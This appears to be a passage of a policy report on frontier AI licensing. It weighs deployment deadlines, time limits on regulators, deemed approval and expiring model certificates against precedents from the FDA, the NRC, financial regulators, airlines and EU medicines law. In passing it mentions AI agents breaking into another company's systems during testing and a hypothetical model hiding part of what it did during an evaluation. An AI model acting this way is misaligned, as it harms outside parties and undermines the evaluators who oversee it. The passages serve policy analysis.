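| Lets ten customers use it in their work | Complies | Complies | Does not comply |
| Offers it to everyone at a price nobody will pay | Complies | Complies | Complies, unless the law regulates price |
| Releases a different, weaker model | Does not comply | Does not comply | Does not comply |

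The last row changes under a company licence, because the developer could then meet the deadline by releasing its weaker model. The law could require the released model to match the best on the market, but a developer that found a flaw in its strongest model would then have no safer model to release.

If internal use counts as deployment, almost any developer can comply without changing its plans. The deadline might still end the licence of a company that had stopped working, but it wouldn't give the public access to anything. It could also encourage a developer to use a model for its own research before anyone had established that the model was safe.

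The rumoured testing at SSI would be a difficult case under the middle definition. If Sutskever's acquaintances were looking for faults, their access would be for evaluation and wouldn't count, but it probably would count if they were using the model for their own work. Most previews involve both, so the regulator would have to decide which purpose mattered more, probably relying on the developer's account.

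A limited preview is the least dangerous way to meet a deadline, and it resembles the first step of a staged approval. A legislature that insisted on a deadline could accept a preview but not internal use. But the preview might never become a wider release, and only a few customers would benefit. Requiring general availability would put the most pressure on the developers with the strongest reasons to hold a model back.

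### The case for a deadline

Supporters of a deadline could argue that earlier release benefits developers as well as users. In Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that OpenAI needed to see its technology in the real world and get feedback from users to develop it further. If some flaws appear only in ordinary use, longer private testing won't reveal them.

This is a good reason for a limited preview, which can provide much of the feedback with less of the danger. It would justify a deadline only if developers often held useful models back for too long. In the worked example, that would happen if the developer lost less than 20 from a delay and the public lost more than 80. If the public lost 100 from the wait because the model could save lives, waiting would have an expected value of −20 and immediate release would still be worth 0, so the deadline would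 help.

The government would usually do better to pay for such a release. The developer in the example values waiting at 70 and release at 60, so a payment slightly above 10 would be enough. The government could offer it only for models whose benefits were clearly large, whereas a general deadline would also force the release of models that should wait. A payment wouldn't work if the developer could earn far more by keeping the model to itself, for example by trading on the financial markets. But a deadline might not work either, because that developer could give up its licence to deploy if it didn't need one to use the model internally.

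Supporters of a deadline also argue that public release would bring outside scrutiny. A developer may use a powerful model for months before outsiders know it exists, and its employees may miss faults that thousands of users would find in a day. Internal secrecy is a real problem, especially since OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems during testing.

A public release would also expose people to the behaviour. Independent experts can examine a model without one if the law gives them access. In Business Today's *‘No one is prepared for the consequences’*, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki calls for safety standards that independent auditors, governments or international bodies could eventually enforce. Zuckerberg also favours outside evaluators, but he would leave their use to each company. Auditors may miss things the public would notice, but this is a reason to give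 more researchers access. Certification before internal use would also bring in outsiders earlier than a deployment deadline would.

The most serious argument for a deadline is that, without one, a developer could keep its best model private, use it to build a better one and repeat the process while everyone else worked with weaker systems. A deployment deadline would force it to share at least some of the results. Serving customers would also take up computing power that the developer might otherwise spend on self-improvement. Zuckerberg has argued that committing most computing power to users is among the best ways to develop AI safely, and says that Meta has made that commitment.

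However, a developer can still use a model internally after releasing it. A developer with 100 units of computing power could sell a model that needs 5 and use the other 95 to build its successor. By the time the deadline for one model arrived, the developer might already be using the next. The revenue from the release could also pay for more research. A deadline might therefore narrow the gap between the models available to the public and those available inside the laboratory without slowing the laboratory's research.

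A government worried about private accumulation could regulate internal use directly. It could require developers to report what their unreleased models can do, certify those models before they take part in AI research, or limit the share of computing power that goes to self-improvement. Pachocki proposes that confidence in safety should constrain how far developers scale up their systems. Under that rule, a developer that didn't understand its latest model would have to slow work on the next one, whereas a deployment deadline could require it to release that model.

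## Time limits on the regulator

Most complaints about licensing concern slow officials rather than idle developers. A government can respond with a review clock, which limits the time it has to make a decision. If the law gives a reviewer 60 days to examine a model, the developer knows when to expect an answer. Once the model is approved, the developer can release it immediately or hold it for another year, a choice that a deployment deadline would take away.

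The start-up in the earlier example finished its model with three months of money left and faced a six-month review. A 60-day limit on review would have let it deploy before the money ran out, provided the regulator kept to the limit and approved the model. The limit also caps R, the months of review, so a developer with a deployment deadline is less likely to lose its licence while waiting for a decision.

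The effect of a time limit depends on when the clock starts and stops. In American banking law, a company's application to acquire a bank counts as approved if the Federal Reserve hasn't decided within 91 days, but the period begins only once the record is complete, so officials who want more time can delay the start by asking for another document. Applicants can abuse the limit too. If the clock kept running while a developer repaired a model that had failed a safety test, the developer could use up the reviewer's time by working slowly.

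### What happens when time runs out

A reviewer has more reason to fear approving a harmful system than delaying or refusing a sound one, which is why legislatures set deadlines for review. The victims of a harmful system are easy to identify, while people who would have benefited from a delayed one often never find out.

The law has to specify what happens to an application if the regulator misses its deadline. Under deemed approval, the application counts as approved. Under deemed refusal, it counts as refused, usually so that the applicant can appeal instead of waiting indefinitely. Suppose the deadline passes for 20 models, and a full review would have found 3 of them dangerous and 17 sound. Deemed approval would allow the 3 dangerous models to be deployed, while deemed refusal would block the 17 sound ones.

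Let q be the share of undecided models that are dangerous, H the harm from releasing a dangerous one, and D the loss from holding back a sound one. Deemed approval is the better default only if

q × H < (1 − q) × D

In the example q is 15%, so deemed approval makes sense if H is less than about 5.7 times D. That might be true of a customer-service chatbot, but it is very unlikely for a model that could help someone start an epidemic. Reviewers also tend to settle the easy cases first, so q will usually be higher among the models still undecided than among all submissions.

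Each default also changes how developers and reviewers behave. Under deemed approval, a developer gains if the reviewer doesn't finish in time, so it has a reason to send a huge file or several applications at once. A reviewer who is running out of time may refuse a sound model just to prevent automatic approval. Under deemed refusal, officials who dislike a model can block it by letting the period expire.

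The FDA lets a company begin human trials of a drug 30 days after submitting its plan unless the agency puts the trial on hold. This default is reasonable because the first trial usually involves only a few dozen people and the FDA can still stop it later. A similar rule could suit a preview of an AI model for a few vetted customers on the developer's own servers, but not the release of its weights. France drew a similar distinction in 2014. It made two months of official silence count as consent for many applications, except where automatic consent would endanger national security or public order.

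### How the FDA responded to its deadlines

The best-studied review deadlines come from the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which Congress passed in 1992. Drug companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency promised to decide 90% of applications within six months for priority drugs, which offer a major improvement on existing treatments, and within twelve months for standard ones. A 1997 law led to a ten-month limit for standard drugs.

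The FDA's deadline is only for reaching a decision, and a drug isn't approved by default if the review runs late. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law requires the agency to meet the deadline. But if it missed too many deadlines, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for its staff.

The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News. However, the number of people in the FDA's drug centre more than doubled between 1981 and 2005, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from the time limits and how much from the extra staff.

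Deadlines have a much clearer effect on when the regulator decides. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) examined 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the rate at which the agency approved drugs that were still waiting. For priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline, the rate was eight times as high in month six as in month four. By month eight it had fallen to a twelfth of its peak.

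Before 1992, there was no such peak in month six. For standard drugs, the peak came in month twelve under the original limit and moved to month ten when the limit changed to ten months. That move would be difficult to explain by anything except the deadline.

### Whether drugs approved at the deadline were less safe

In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and the Harvard physician Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. About 14% of them received a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3% of other drugs.

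The FDA said that it could not reproduce these numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five black-box warnings but replied that the FDA's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety* reports that in the corrected data, 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The gap had shrunk from almost fivefold to threefold. These percentages amount to about 13 near-deadline drugs and 11 others, so a few corrections could change the result considerably.

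The 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and colleagues covered 337 drugs and used several measures of safety. A drug counted as near-deadline if the FDA approved it in the deadline month or the month before. The comparisons adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority, the company's experience and the year of submission. The ranges in the table are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

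| Later event | Near-deadline drugs compared with others | Range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts (247 drugs) | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Withdrawal of a dosage form | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The range for withdrawals is so wide because very few drugs are ever withdrawn. The last result is compatible with no effect at all.

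Carpenter and colleagues suspect that officials run short of time at the end of a review, when they settle the wording of the label and consult outside experts. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. There is weaker evidence that committees saw fewer of the drugs approved near the deadline, since the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

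Another possible explanation is that some of the comparison drugs were safer because of additional evidence, even if nobody rushed the drugs approved just before a deadline. The study measured time from a drug's first submission. If the FDA sends an application back, the company can resubmit it with more evidence, which starts a new clock. A drug approved at the end of that second clock belongs to the comparison group. According to Fierce Pharma, an FDA official told an industry conference that the agency approved the vast majority of drugs at or just before a deadline. In the corrected 2008 data, only 28% were in that category, and second clocks may explain the difference.

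FDA economists have repeatedly disputed the finding. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli write that the 2012 data contain clear errors and leave out obvious factors. Once they corrected both, the link with safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017), Schick, Miller and colleagues then studied more than 200 drugs submitted after November 1997. Neither closeness to the deadline nor the size of the clinical trials predicted warnings or withdrawals, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. But only 11 of the drugs were withdrawn and 30 received warnings, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

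*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), a *JAMA* study from outside this dispute, partly supports Carpenter's side. It covers 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Safety events were 1.9 times as frequent among products approved near the deadline, but less than half as frequent among those reviewed in under 200 days. Quick reviews are not always careless, since the FDA may finish early when the evidence is clear and reach the deadline when it isn't.

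Officials also rush approvals without a statutory deadline, so abolishing one would not end the practice. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 18.6% of drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the share if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also bunched at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges later had more adverse effects, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to officials hurrying to finish pending work.

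Together, the studies leave little doubt that deadlines bunch decisions, and give some reason to think the bunched decisions are worse. They can't show whether the deadlines did more harm than good, because patients also got useful drugs sooner. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the net effect may have been positive.

A similar clock would probably be riskier for frontier AI. A drug company finishes its main trials before the FDA's clock starts, so a hurried reviewer still has that evidence but considers it less carefully. Much of an AI model's testing would take place during the review, so hurrying would also reduce the amount of evidence available.

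### Eighteen months for a reactor

President Trump set a stricter limit for nuclear power in May 2025. Executive Order 14300 told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write rules requiring a final decision within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on an application to keep an existing one running. The NRC may pause a deadline only if the applicant fails to do its part. The order set a target of November 2026 for the final rules.

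The order caps the hourly fees that the NRC can collect for a review, so the agency would have to pay for any overrun from other funds, but a late decision would not count as approval. The cap discourages unnecessary work, but it also makes the most difficult applications the most expensive for the regulator, and those are the ones where extra months of work are most likely to be worthwhile.

The NRC has already worked faster. TerraPower, co-founded by Bill Gates, applied in March 2024 to build a new type of reactor in Wyoming. NRC staff had planned a 27-month safety review but finished it in about 18 months, in December 2025, and the commission granted the construction permit in March 2026. The order explains only part of this speed, because the review was well under way when Trump signed it and Congress had already told the NRC in a 2024 law to be more efficient.

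TerraPower chose the two-step procedure, so it still needs an operating licence after the permit. A problem that the faster review missed could emerge at that second step or once the reactor is running. It is too early to know whether the shorter review was as good as the longer one would have been.

Other changes at the NRC will make the deadline's effect hard to isolate. The same order called for staff cuts, though it allowed the teams that license new reactors to grow. A month later, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners. Reviewers who think their jobs depend on pleasing the White House may approve a doubtful design however much time they have to review it.

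### New York's clock for changed systems

Section 519 of the New York State Assembly bill limits how long the regulator can take to review changes to the source code of a licensed high-risk AI system. The time limit and what happens when it expires depend on how large the change is.

| Event | What the bill covers | Time for the decision | If the secretary of state does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
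| Update | Corrections, minor improvements, and changes meant to increase performance or security | None | The developer needs no approval |
| Modification or upgrade | A new way of making decisions, or new functions | 30 business days, plus up to 30 more | The change counts as approved |
| Rewrite | In effect a new version, or a change that undoes most of the original findings | 180 business days, plus up to 180 days | Unclear |
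| First licence | A system without a licence | No limit | The developer keeps waiting |

For a modification or upgrade, the developer must explain the purpose, describe the new functions and assess the new risks. The secretary can refuse, but must give reasons and list the steps that would lead to approval. If the secretary extends the review period, the developer waits about twelve weeks at most.

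A rewrite gets the same examination as a new application, with a basic period of about 36 weeks and a maximum of around 14 months. The bill requires rewrites to meet "the same standards" as smaller changes, so a developer could argue that deemed approval applies to them too. The secretary could answer that the separate requirement for a letter of approval or rejection replaces deemed approval. One sentence in the bill could settle this, and for frontier models it should rule out deemed approval.

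Limiting deemed approval to smaller changes is sensible in principle, but the definitions don't do this reliably. Exempt updates include any change "intended to increase the functionality, compatibility, security or performance of the system". A developer could describe a large gain in capability as better performance. It could also retrain a model, changing the weights but almost none of the source code, and it isn't clear that section 519 would then apply.

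The secretary has some recourse if an application that should have been refused is deemed approved. Deemed approval doesn't limit the secretary's other powers, and section 515 allows a suspension of up to 30 days without a hearing if there is a substantial risk of public harm. A suspension works for a model on the developer's servers, but not for released weights.

The bill's time limits favour companies that already have a licence. A licensed company can go ahead with an upgrade if the regulator doesn't answer within twelve weeks, but the regulator has no deadline for deciding on a first licence. An additional system needs a supplemental licence on the same terms as a first one, so established developers would have good reason to present each new model as an upgrade of the last.

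### Review periods and the pace of releases

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. If New York had treated the newer model as an upgrade, the basic six-week review would have taken up most of the time between the two releases, and an extended review would have taken longer than that. If the state had treated the model as a rewrite, a review that began on 1 September would have ended in May 2027, even without an extension.

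Serious evaluation can take longer than the shorter of these periods. Automated tests may need only hours or days, and experts can do useful work in a few weeks of trying to draw out dangerous behaviour. But a trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work needs volunteers, a laboratory and weeks or months of practice. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in 2023. The window of up to 30 days in Executive Order 14409 leaves time only for the quicker methods.

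Unexpected results are the main difficulty with a short time limit. Suppose a reviewer finds in week five of six that a model hid part of what it did during a test. Finding out whether this was a fluke might require new tests, and the reviewer would have one week left to run them. New York's single extension would help only if the problem takes less than six more weeks to understand.

Shortening the deadline also doesn't reduce the work. Suppose developers submit 24 models a year and a good review of each takes 300 person-weeks. The regulator then needs about 138 reviewers working all year. If it has 70, it can either spend only about 150 person-weeks on each model or let a backlog grow. A shorter deadline rules out the backlog, so the reviews become less thorough.

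### Faster review without a default

Hiring more reviewers would address the cause of the delay, and fees can pay for them. ControlAI proposes that licensed companies fund its proposed regulator, partly to ensure that it acts promptly, and the New York State Assembly bill requires fees to cover at least the system's full running costs. Because developers would fund both schemes, the amount they pay should not depend on how often the regulator approves applications or whether it meets a target date. Scaling fees to a company's size, as the New York bill does, keeps them from becoming another barrier to start-ups.

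A deadline can still be useful if missing it leads to something milder than automatic approval. The regulator might have to publish its reasons for the delay, refund part of the fee and pass the case to a more senior official. The developer could also ask a court to order a decision by a certain date. American courts can already do this when a federal agency delays unreasonably, but a statute would have to make the process much quicker for frontier AI. These measures put pressure on officials without releasing a model before its review is finished.

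Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies for bunched decisions, both of which would also suit AI. A regulator could spread its approvals evenly over the year, or re-examine some products approved in busy periods before giving them final approval. Re-examination would be useful when several developers submit models within days of each other, as tends to happen when they are racing to launch.

Continuous supervision could shorten reviews by starting them earlier. Bank regulators already supervise large banks this way. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. The teams read internal reports, met managers and could demand almost any document. A similar team at a frontier developer would follow the training run, see early test results and know which safeguards had failed before. When the model was ready, the team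 would mainly need to examine what was new. It could also monitor internal use, which a review before release does not cover.

Teams of 20 for each of five frontier developers would require 100 people, which an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year can afford. The larger problem may be keeping the supervisors independent. People who work with one company every day can come to share its view of risk, and some will hope for a job there. Rotating them between companies reduces this danger but loses some of the detailed knowledge that makes the method fast.

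Supervisors can find a problem and still fail to get it fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023. A supervisory team inside an AI developer would therefore supplement certification rather than replace it, and someone would still need the power to refuse certification.

Automatic approval of products similar to those already licensed could free reviewers for harder cases. ControlAI proposes this for products built on a licensed model. A new product would qualify if it was substantially similar to a licensed one and its capabilities had not significantly improved. It might still need approval from the regulator of its own sector, such as medicine. Automatic approval would depend on the product itself, whereas deemed approval takes effect when the regulator misses a deadline.

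The danger is that small differences add up. If each version of a model is 5% more capable than the last and qualifies as similar to it, the tenth new version will be 63% more capable than the original without anyone having fully examined it. The FDA has had this problem with medical devices it clears because they resemble earlier ones. In 2010, DePuy recalled a metal hip implant that had reached the market this way.

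A regulator can limit the drift by comparing each new version with the last one that went through a full review, instead of with the version just before it. It would also have to run a short set of its own tests, because two models can share a design and most of their training data but have different capabilities.

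## Lapse of unused approvals where licences are not scarce

Where licences are limited, cancelling an unused one can make room for another applicant. Frontier AI licences would probably be open to every developer that qualifies, so this reason would probably not apply to them. But regulators in other fields sometimes cancel unused permissions even when nobody is waiting for them. The facts behind an approval may have changed, the public may trust a permission that no longer means much, and a holder that has stopped working is hard to supervise.

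### Financial permissions that mislead customers

A British firm needs permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for each regulated activity, such as giving investment advice. The FCA does not limit the number of permissions, so an unused one does not stop another firm from getting its own. But a firm with an unused permission still appears on the FCA's public register, and customers may assume that the FCA regulates everything the firm sells.

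London Capital & Finance sold investors high-risk bonds that fell outside FCA regulation, while advertising that the FCA had authorised the company. It collapsed in January 2019, owing about £237 million to some 11,600 people. Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a retired judge, criticised the FCA's supervision in a December 2020 report. A new power to cancel unused permissions was meant to address one of her key findings, according to National Law Review's *Use it or lose it*.

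The FCA could already remove a permission that a firm hadn't used for 12 months. Under its rules, a firm can also lose a permission by failing to start the activity within a period of at least 12 months (FCA, 2022). Steed (2022), in *FCA to strike off firms that don't use regulatory permissions*, described the wait as a loophole for fraudsters, who could get onto the register and use it to sell unregulated products. Since May 2022 the FCA has not had to wait 12 months, according to its *New cancellation and variation power*. It sends two warnings and can cancel the permission 28 days after the first if the firm doesn't take appropriate action (BVRLA, *FCA regulatory permission*).

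The FCA may treat unpaid fees, missing returns and missing annual declarations as signs that a firm is inactive. Regulators also rely on returns and declarations to supervise small firms remotely, so a dormant firm that stops sending them is hard to monitor. Between May 2021 and the introduction of the new power, the FCA assessed 1,090 firms' use of their permissions. As a result, 264 firms applied to cancel their permissions and 47 to modify them, together more than a quarter of those assessed. The FCA probably chose firms it already suspected of being inactive, and the figures don't show how many had misled anyone.

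Cancellation is fairly mild. The FCA records it on the register and can reverse it if the firm applies. A regulator of frontier AI might face the same problem with its own register, because a developer could use one model's certificate to advertise another that nobody had examined. Listing the exact version examined and the date of its review would prevent most of the confusion without cancelling any approvals.

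### Airlines that stop flying

Before a new American airline can carry passengers, the Department of Transportation (DOT) must review its managers, finances and record of obeying the law, and find it "fit, willing, and able". According to eCFR's *Revocation for dormancy*, an airline that doesn't start flying within a year, or later stops for a year, no longer counts as fit despite the earlier finding, and its authority "shall be revoked". Only flights under the airline's own operating certificate count.

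An airline that stops flying for less than a year must also satisfy the DOT before it flies again. It has to file up-to-date information at least 45 days in advance, or swear that nothing has changed, and then wait for a decision. The one-year clock stops during the review, so the airline can't lose its authority because the DOT is slow, and a favourable decision starts a new year. An airline that stops flying on 1 March 2027 and files on 1 December has three months left. If the DOT finds it fit on 1 May 2028, the airline has until 1 May 2029 to resume flights.

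The same concern shapes how the DOT handles extensions. California Pacific Airlines suspended its flights in January 2019 and obtained an extension, but the DOT refused another and revoked its authority in October 2020. According to ch-aviation's *US DOT revokes authority of California Pacific Airlines*, the DOT generally expects an airline asking for more time to show that it is still fit and well advanced in its preparations to fly. This differs from the treatment of mobile operators, who can get more time after missing a construction deadline by pointing to causes beyond their control.

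The DOT doesn't always enforce the rule promptly. View from the Wing's *Continental Airlines Last Flew In 2012* reports that the DOT revoked the certificates of Continental, AirTran, US Airways and Virgin America together, years after all four had stopped flying. The delay was probably harmless, since each had merged into an airline that was still operating. But a rule that depends on officials noticing inactivity can go unenforced for years. An expiry date avoids this because the certificate ends without anyone having to act.

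### The medicines sunset clause

Since the mid-2000s, European law has had a use requirement for medicines known as the sunset clause. Under the current directive, a national marketing authorisation lapses if the company doesn't put the medicine on the market within three years, or if the medicine is later absent from that country's market for three consecutive years, according to Abreu Advogados' *New Rules on the Validity of Marketing Authorisations for Medicinal Products* (2026). Authorities can make exceptions on public health grounds. The main justification given in the 2004 reform that introduced the clause was the administrative burden of maintaining unused authorisations. Even if no patient takes the drug, the company has to keep the file up to date and officials have to process the changes.

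Until now, an authorisation has normally lasted five years and become unlimited after one renewal. According to Loyens & Loeff's *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026), the European Parliament adopted a reform on 25 November 2026 that will make most new authorisations unlimited from the start. The European Medicines Agency said this would avoid unnecessary renewal work, except where safety required a renewal, in a statement reprinted in Debrecen Sun's *EMA welcomes political agreement on new EU pharmaceutical legislation* (2025).

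Accounts differ on whether the EU's pharmaceutical reform keeps the sunset clause. An early plan would have abolished it, according to Citeline's *EU Proposes To Chop EMA Committees, Drop Five-Year Renewals*. A February 2026 compromise text from the Council of the EU lists exceptions to unlimited validity, and failure to sell the medicine isn't one of them. But Abreu Advogados wrote in June that the new directive would keep the lapse and give authorities more discretion over it. Abolition seems more likely, given the Council's wording. Most of the reform applies only from December 2028, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica*, so the old clause should continue until then.

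The reform also lets governments respond when a company doesn't supply a medicine in their country. Under the February text, a country has a year from authorisation to ask the company to supply it. If the company still hasn't done so after three years and has no good excuse, it loses its market protection in that country. On the standard terms that Loyens & Loeff describes, competitors could then enter after eight years instead of nine. This puts pressure on the company while leaving it authorised to sell a safe medicine.

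One provision of the Council of the EU text comes close to a deployment deadline. If a company already sells a medicine for other uses and obtains approval to treat children with it, the company has two years to offer it for children wherever the medicine is on sale. The deadline is meant to get the treatment to children, since an unused approval doesn't block rivals. But the company already makes the medicine and regulators have examined the new use, so there is little left to learn by waiting. The closest AI equivalent would be a certified medical version of an existing commercial chatbot. There would be many more unanswered questions about a new frontier model.

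### Nuclear licences that nobody used

American nuclear regulators have taken the opposite approach. Between 2012 and 2018, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted combined licences to build and operate 14 reactors at eight sites. Only the two at Vogtle have been completed. The owners of the Summer plant in South Carolina abandoned construction in 2017, and the companies at the other six sites never began. DTE Energy had not decided to build its new reactor at Fermi, in Michigan, when it received the licence in 2015.

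These licences have no deadline for starting work. The 40-year operating period begins only when the NRC finds that the finished plant meets its acceptance criteria, so a licence for an unbuilt reactor can remain in force indefinitely. The companies at two of the six sites asked the NRC to end their licences in 2018, and the others kept theirs. Keeping a licence preserves the value of years of review for a company that may want to build when electricity demand rises. Summer's owners also gave up their licences, so when one of them began looking in 2025 for a partner to finish the plant, it no longer had permission to build.

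An unused nuclear licence does little harm, because an empty site can't melt down and the licence doesn't stop another company from building elsewhere. The NRC can also update its requirements without ending the licence. In March 2012, a month after it licensed the new Vogtle reactors, it ordered their owners and other reactor operators to prepare for disasters like the one at Fukushima the year before.

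The older procedure, which begins with a construction permit, does have a deadline. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the permit expires if the company hasn't completed the plant by a stated date, but the NRC can extend that date for good cause. The second reactor at Watts Bar in Tennessee received its permit in 1973 and its operating licence in 2015, and if a regulator is willing to extend a deadline for that long, the deadline mostly creates paperwork.

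Idle nuclear licences are tolerable because building a reactor takes years, which gives the NRC time to impose new requirements and inspect the result. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, can release a finished model in minutes. If its certificate never expired, the developer could release the model on the basis of a three-year-old review before anyone had a chance to repeat it.

### Permission for a bank that isn't ready

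British bank regulators limit how long a new bank can operate before it has finished preparing. Investors are reluctant to fund a new bank's systems until it has a licence, so since 2013 regulators have offered an optional stage called mobilisation. The bank receives its licence early, with restrictions that usually limit its total deposits to £50,000, and has up to 12 months to finish preparing.

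During that time, it must raise the rest of its capital, finish and test its computer systems, hire its remaining senior staff and complete its plans for managing risk. It then applies to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, to lift the restrictions. If it isn't ready, the restrictions remain and the regulators can cancel its permission.

Monzo entered mobilisation in August 2016 and left it in April 2017. Bank North, a lender to small businesses, received its restricted permission in August 2021 but couldn't raise enough money to continue, and announced in October 2022 that it would close. Because of the limit on deposits, its failure put very little customer money at risk. The 12-month limit isn't always strict, since Revolut entered mobilisation in July 2024 and was still in it more than a year later.

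A similar time limit could apply to the first stage of a staged AI release, when only a few vetted customers have access. The reviewer might give the developer 12 months to complete the remaining tests, secure the weights and set up a system for detecting misuse. If the developer finished in time, the reviewer would lift the restriction on access. Otherwise the limited release would end, and the developer could apply again later. The time limit would protect the public by preventing an unfinished system from staying in use indefinitely.

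Capping a bank's deposits limits harm better than capping an AI model's customers. A bank with £50,000 in deposits can lose at most £50,000 of its depositors' money, but just one of a model's ten customers could do enormous damage by using it to attack a hospital network. The restrictions on a preview would therefore have to cover what the model can do as well as who can use it, for example by keeping it off the open internet.

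### A certificate with an expiry date

A certificate for a frontier model could go out of date even if the model never changed. Evaluators find better ways to reveal hidden abilities, users share methods for getting round safeguards, and new tools can make an old model more dangerous. Suppose ten dangerous models go through review, the tests catch five, and the other five receive certificates. If better tests a year later would catch eight, including the original five, repeating the review would identify three of the five certified models.

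Lack of use is a poor measure of how outdated an AI model's certificate is. An airline that keeps flying gives inspectors new information every day, so a year without flights is a reasonable sign that the government's information is old. An AI model in regular use also produces information, but its certificate is still based on the original tests, and the developer cannot detect some misuse. The expiry period should therefore run from the last full review, whether or not anyone has used the model.

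A clause along these lines would be enough:

> A certificate covers only the version of the model that the regulator examined, and expires twelve months after issue, whether or not the developer has deployed the model. The regulator must renew it if a fresh review finds that the model meets the requirements then in force. A developer may let a certificate expire without penalty, but must keep the model secure for as long as it holds the weights.

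By comparison, the version of a deployment deadline that is easiest to defend, with the period starting at certification, would say:

> A developer must make a certified model available to third parties within twelve months of certification, or lose its licence.

The duty to keep a model secure after its approval expires is important because the weights remain just as attractive to thieves. Medicines law has a similar rule. Under the Council of the EU text, when an authorisation is withdrawn, the company's duties towards medicines it has already sold continue for an appropriate period.

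The twelve-month period is a judgement, and the right length depends on how quickly tests improve and how many reviewers the government has. Suppose the regulator in the earlier example, which spends 300 person-weeks on each of 24 models a year, needs 100 for each renewal. If half the models are still in use after a year, renewals add 1,200 person-weeks to the original 7,200, or about 17%. With a six-month period, all 24 might need one renewal and half of them a second, which would increase the original workload by 50%. Reviewers would then have less time for new models, which may be more dangerous than the old ones.

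The European decision to abolish most renewals for medicines is a fair objection to this clause, because regular renewals can become a formality that takes up experts' time. But a medicine's chemical composition stays the same, and doctors continue to report its side effects. Even under the new medicines law, if a company can't provide complete data, the authority must reassess the medicine within two years, and the authorisation lasts only five years unless the authority renews it. Certificates for frontier models would rest on incomplete evidence for the foreseeable future, so a short period is easier to justify.

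Under the same law, a company that applies for renewal at least nine months before its authorisation ends can keep selling the medicine until the authority decides. An AI law could similarly let developers who applied three months early keep offering models already in use while the regulator decides. Otherwise a backlog might shut down a service that hospitals relied on. The regulator would still need the power to suspend a model if the new tests found a serious danger.

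An expiry date could also push a developer to release a model too soon. In the earlier example, a developer lost 10 by waiting and avoided 20 in expected harm to itself. If waiting also meant paying 12 for another review, the developer would lose 22 to avoid 20, so it would release the model immediately. The draft clause mostly avoids this problem because a model on the developer's servers needs renewal whether or not it has been released. But a developer could publish a model's weights the day before the certificate expired and never need another review, so a legislature should require a short new check in the month before any release of weights.

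### The two clauses in four cases

The expiring certificate and the deployment deadline have very different effects when a developer holds back a model, uses it privately or changes it.

| Case | Expiring certificate | Deployment deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A model withheld for safety | The developer can let the certificate expire and apply again | The developer must release the model or lose its licence |
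| A model used only internally | Continued use needs another review, if the law covers internal use | The developer must give outsiders access or lose its licence |
| A licence held to block a rival | No effect | May free the licence, if the number is limited |
| A certified model altered before release | The altered version needs a review | The developer has less time to make the change, and nobody has to examine it |

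A developer that withholds a model for safety, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, loses nothing when the certificate expires unless it later decides to release the model. It would then have to pay for another review, which would use the latest tests and could examine the problem that caused the delay. If a better model had replaced the old one by then, nobody would need to spend time on a renewal.

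For a model used only internally, the effect of an expiring certificate depends on whether the law requires one for internal use. If it does, the developer must return for a review every year, and the regulator can check whether the developer now uses the model for more dangerous work. If the law covers only release to outsiders, the developer can let the certificate expire and continue its research. The deployment deadline has the same gap, since the developer could give up its permission to sell the model and keep using it.

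The expiring certificate does not stop a company from holding a scarce licence to keep a rival out, because the certificate covers a model and the company would keep its licence after the certificate expired. A government that limited the number of licences should therefore address blocking through the company licence and use the certificate for safety.

When a developer alters a certified model, the certificate's expiry date matters less than its restriction to the version the regulator examined. Without that restriction, a developer could get a cautious model certified, retrain it the next week and release the new version eleven months after the original finding. Read literally, however, the restriction would require a new review after every small security repair. The law should therefore let developers make such repairs after notifying the regulator, as *Certified Safe* proposes.
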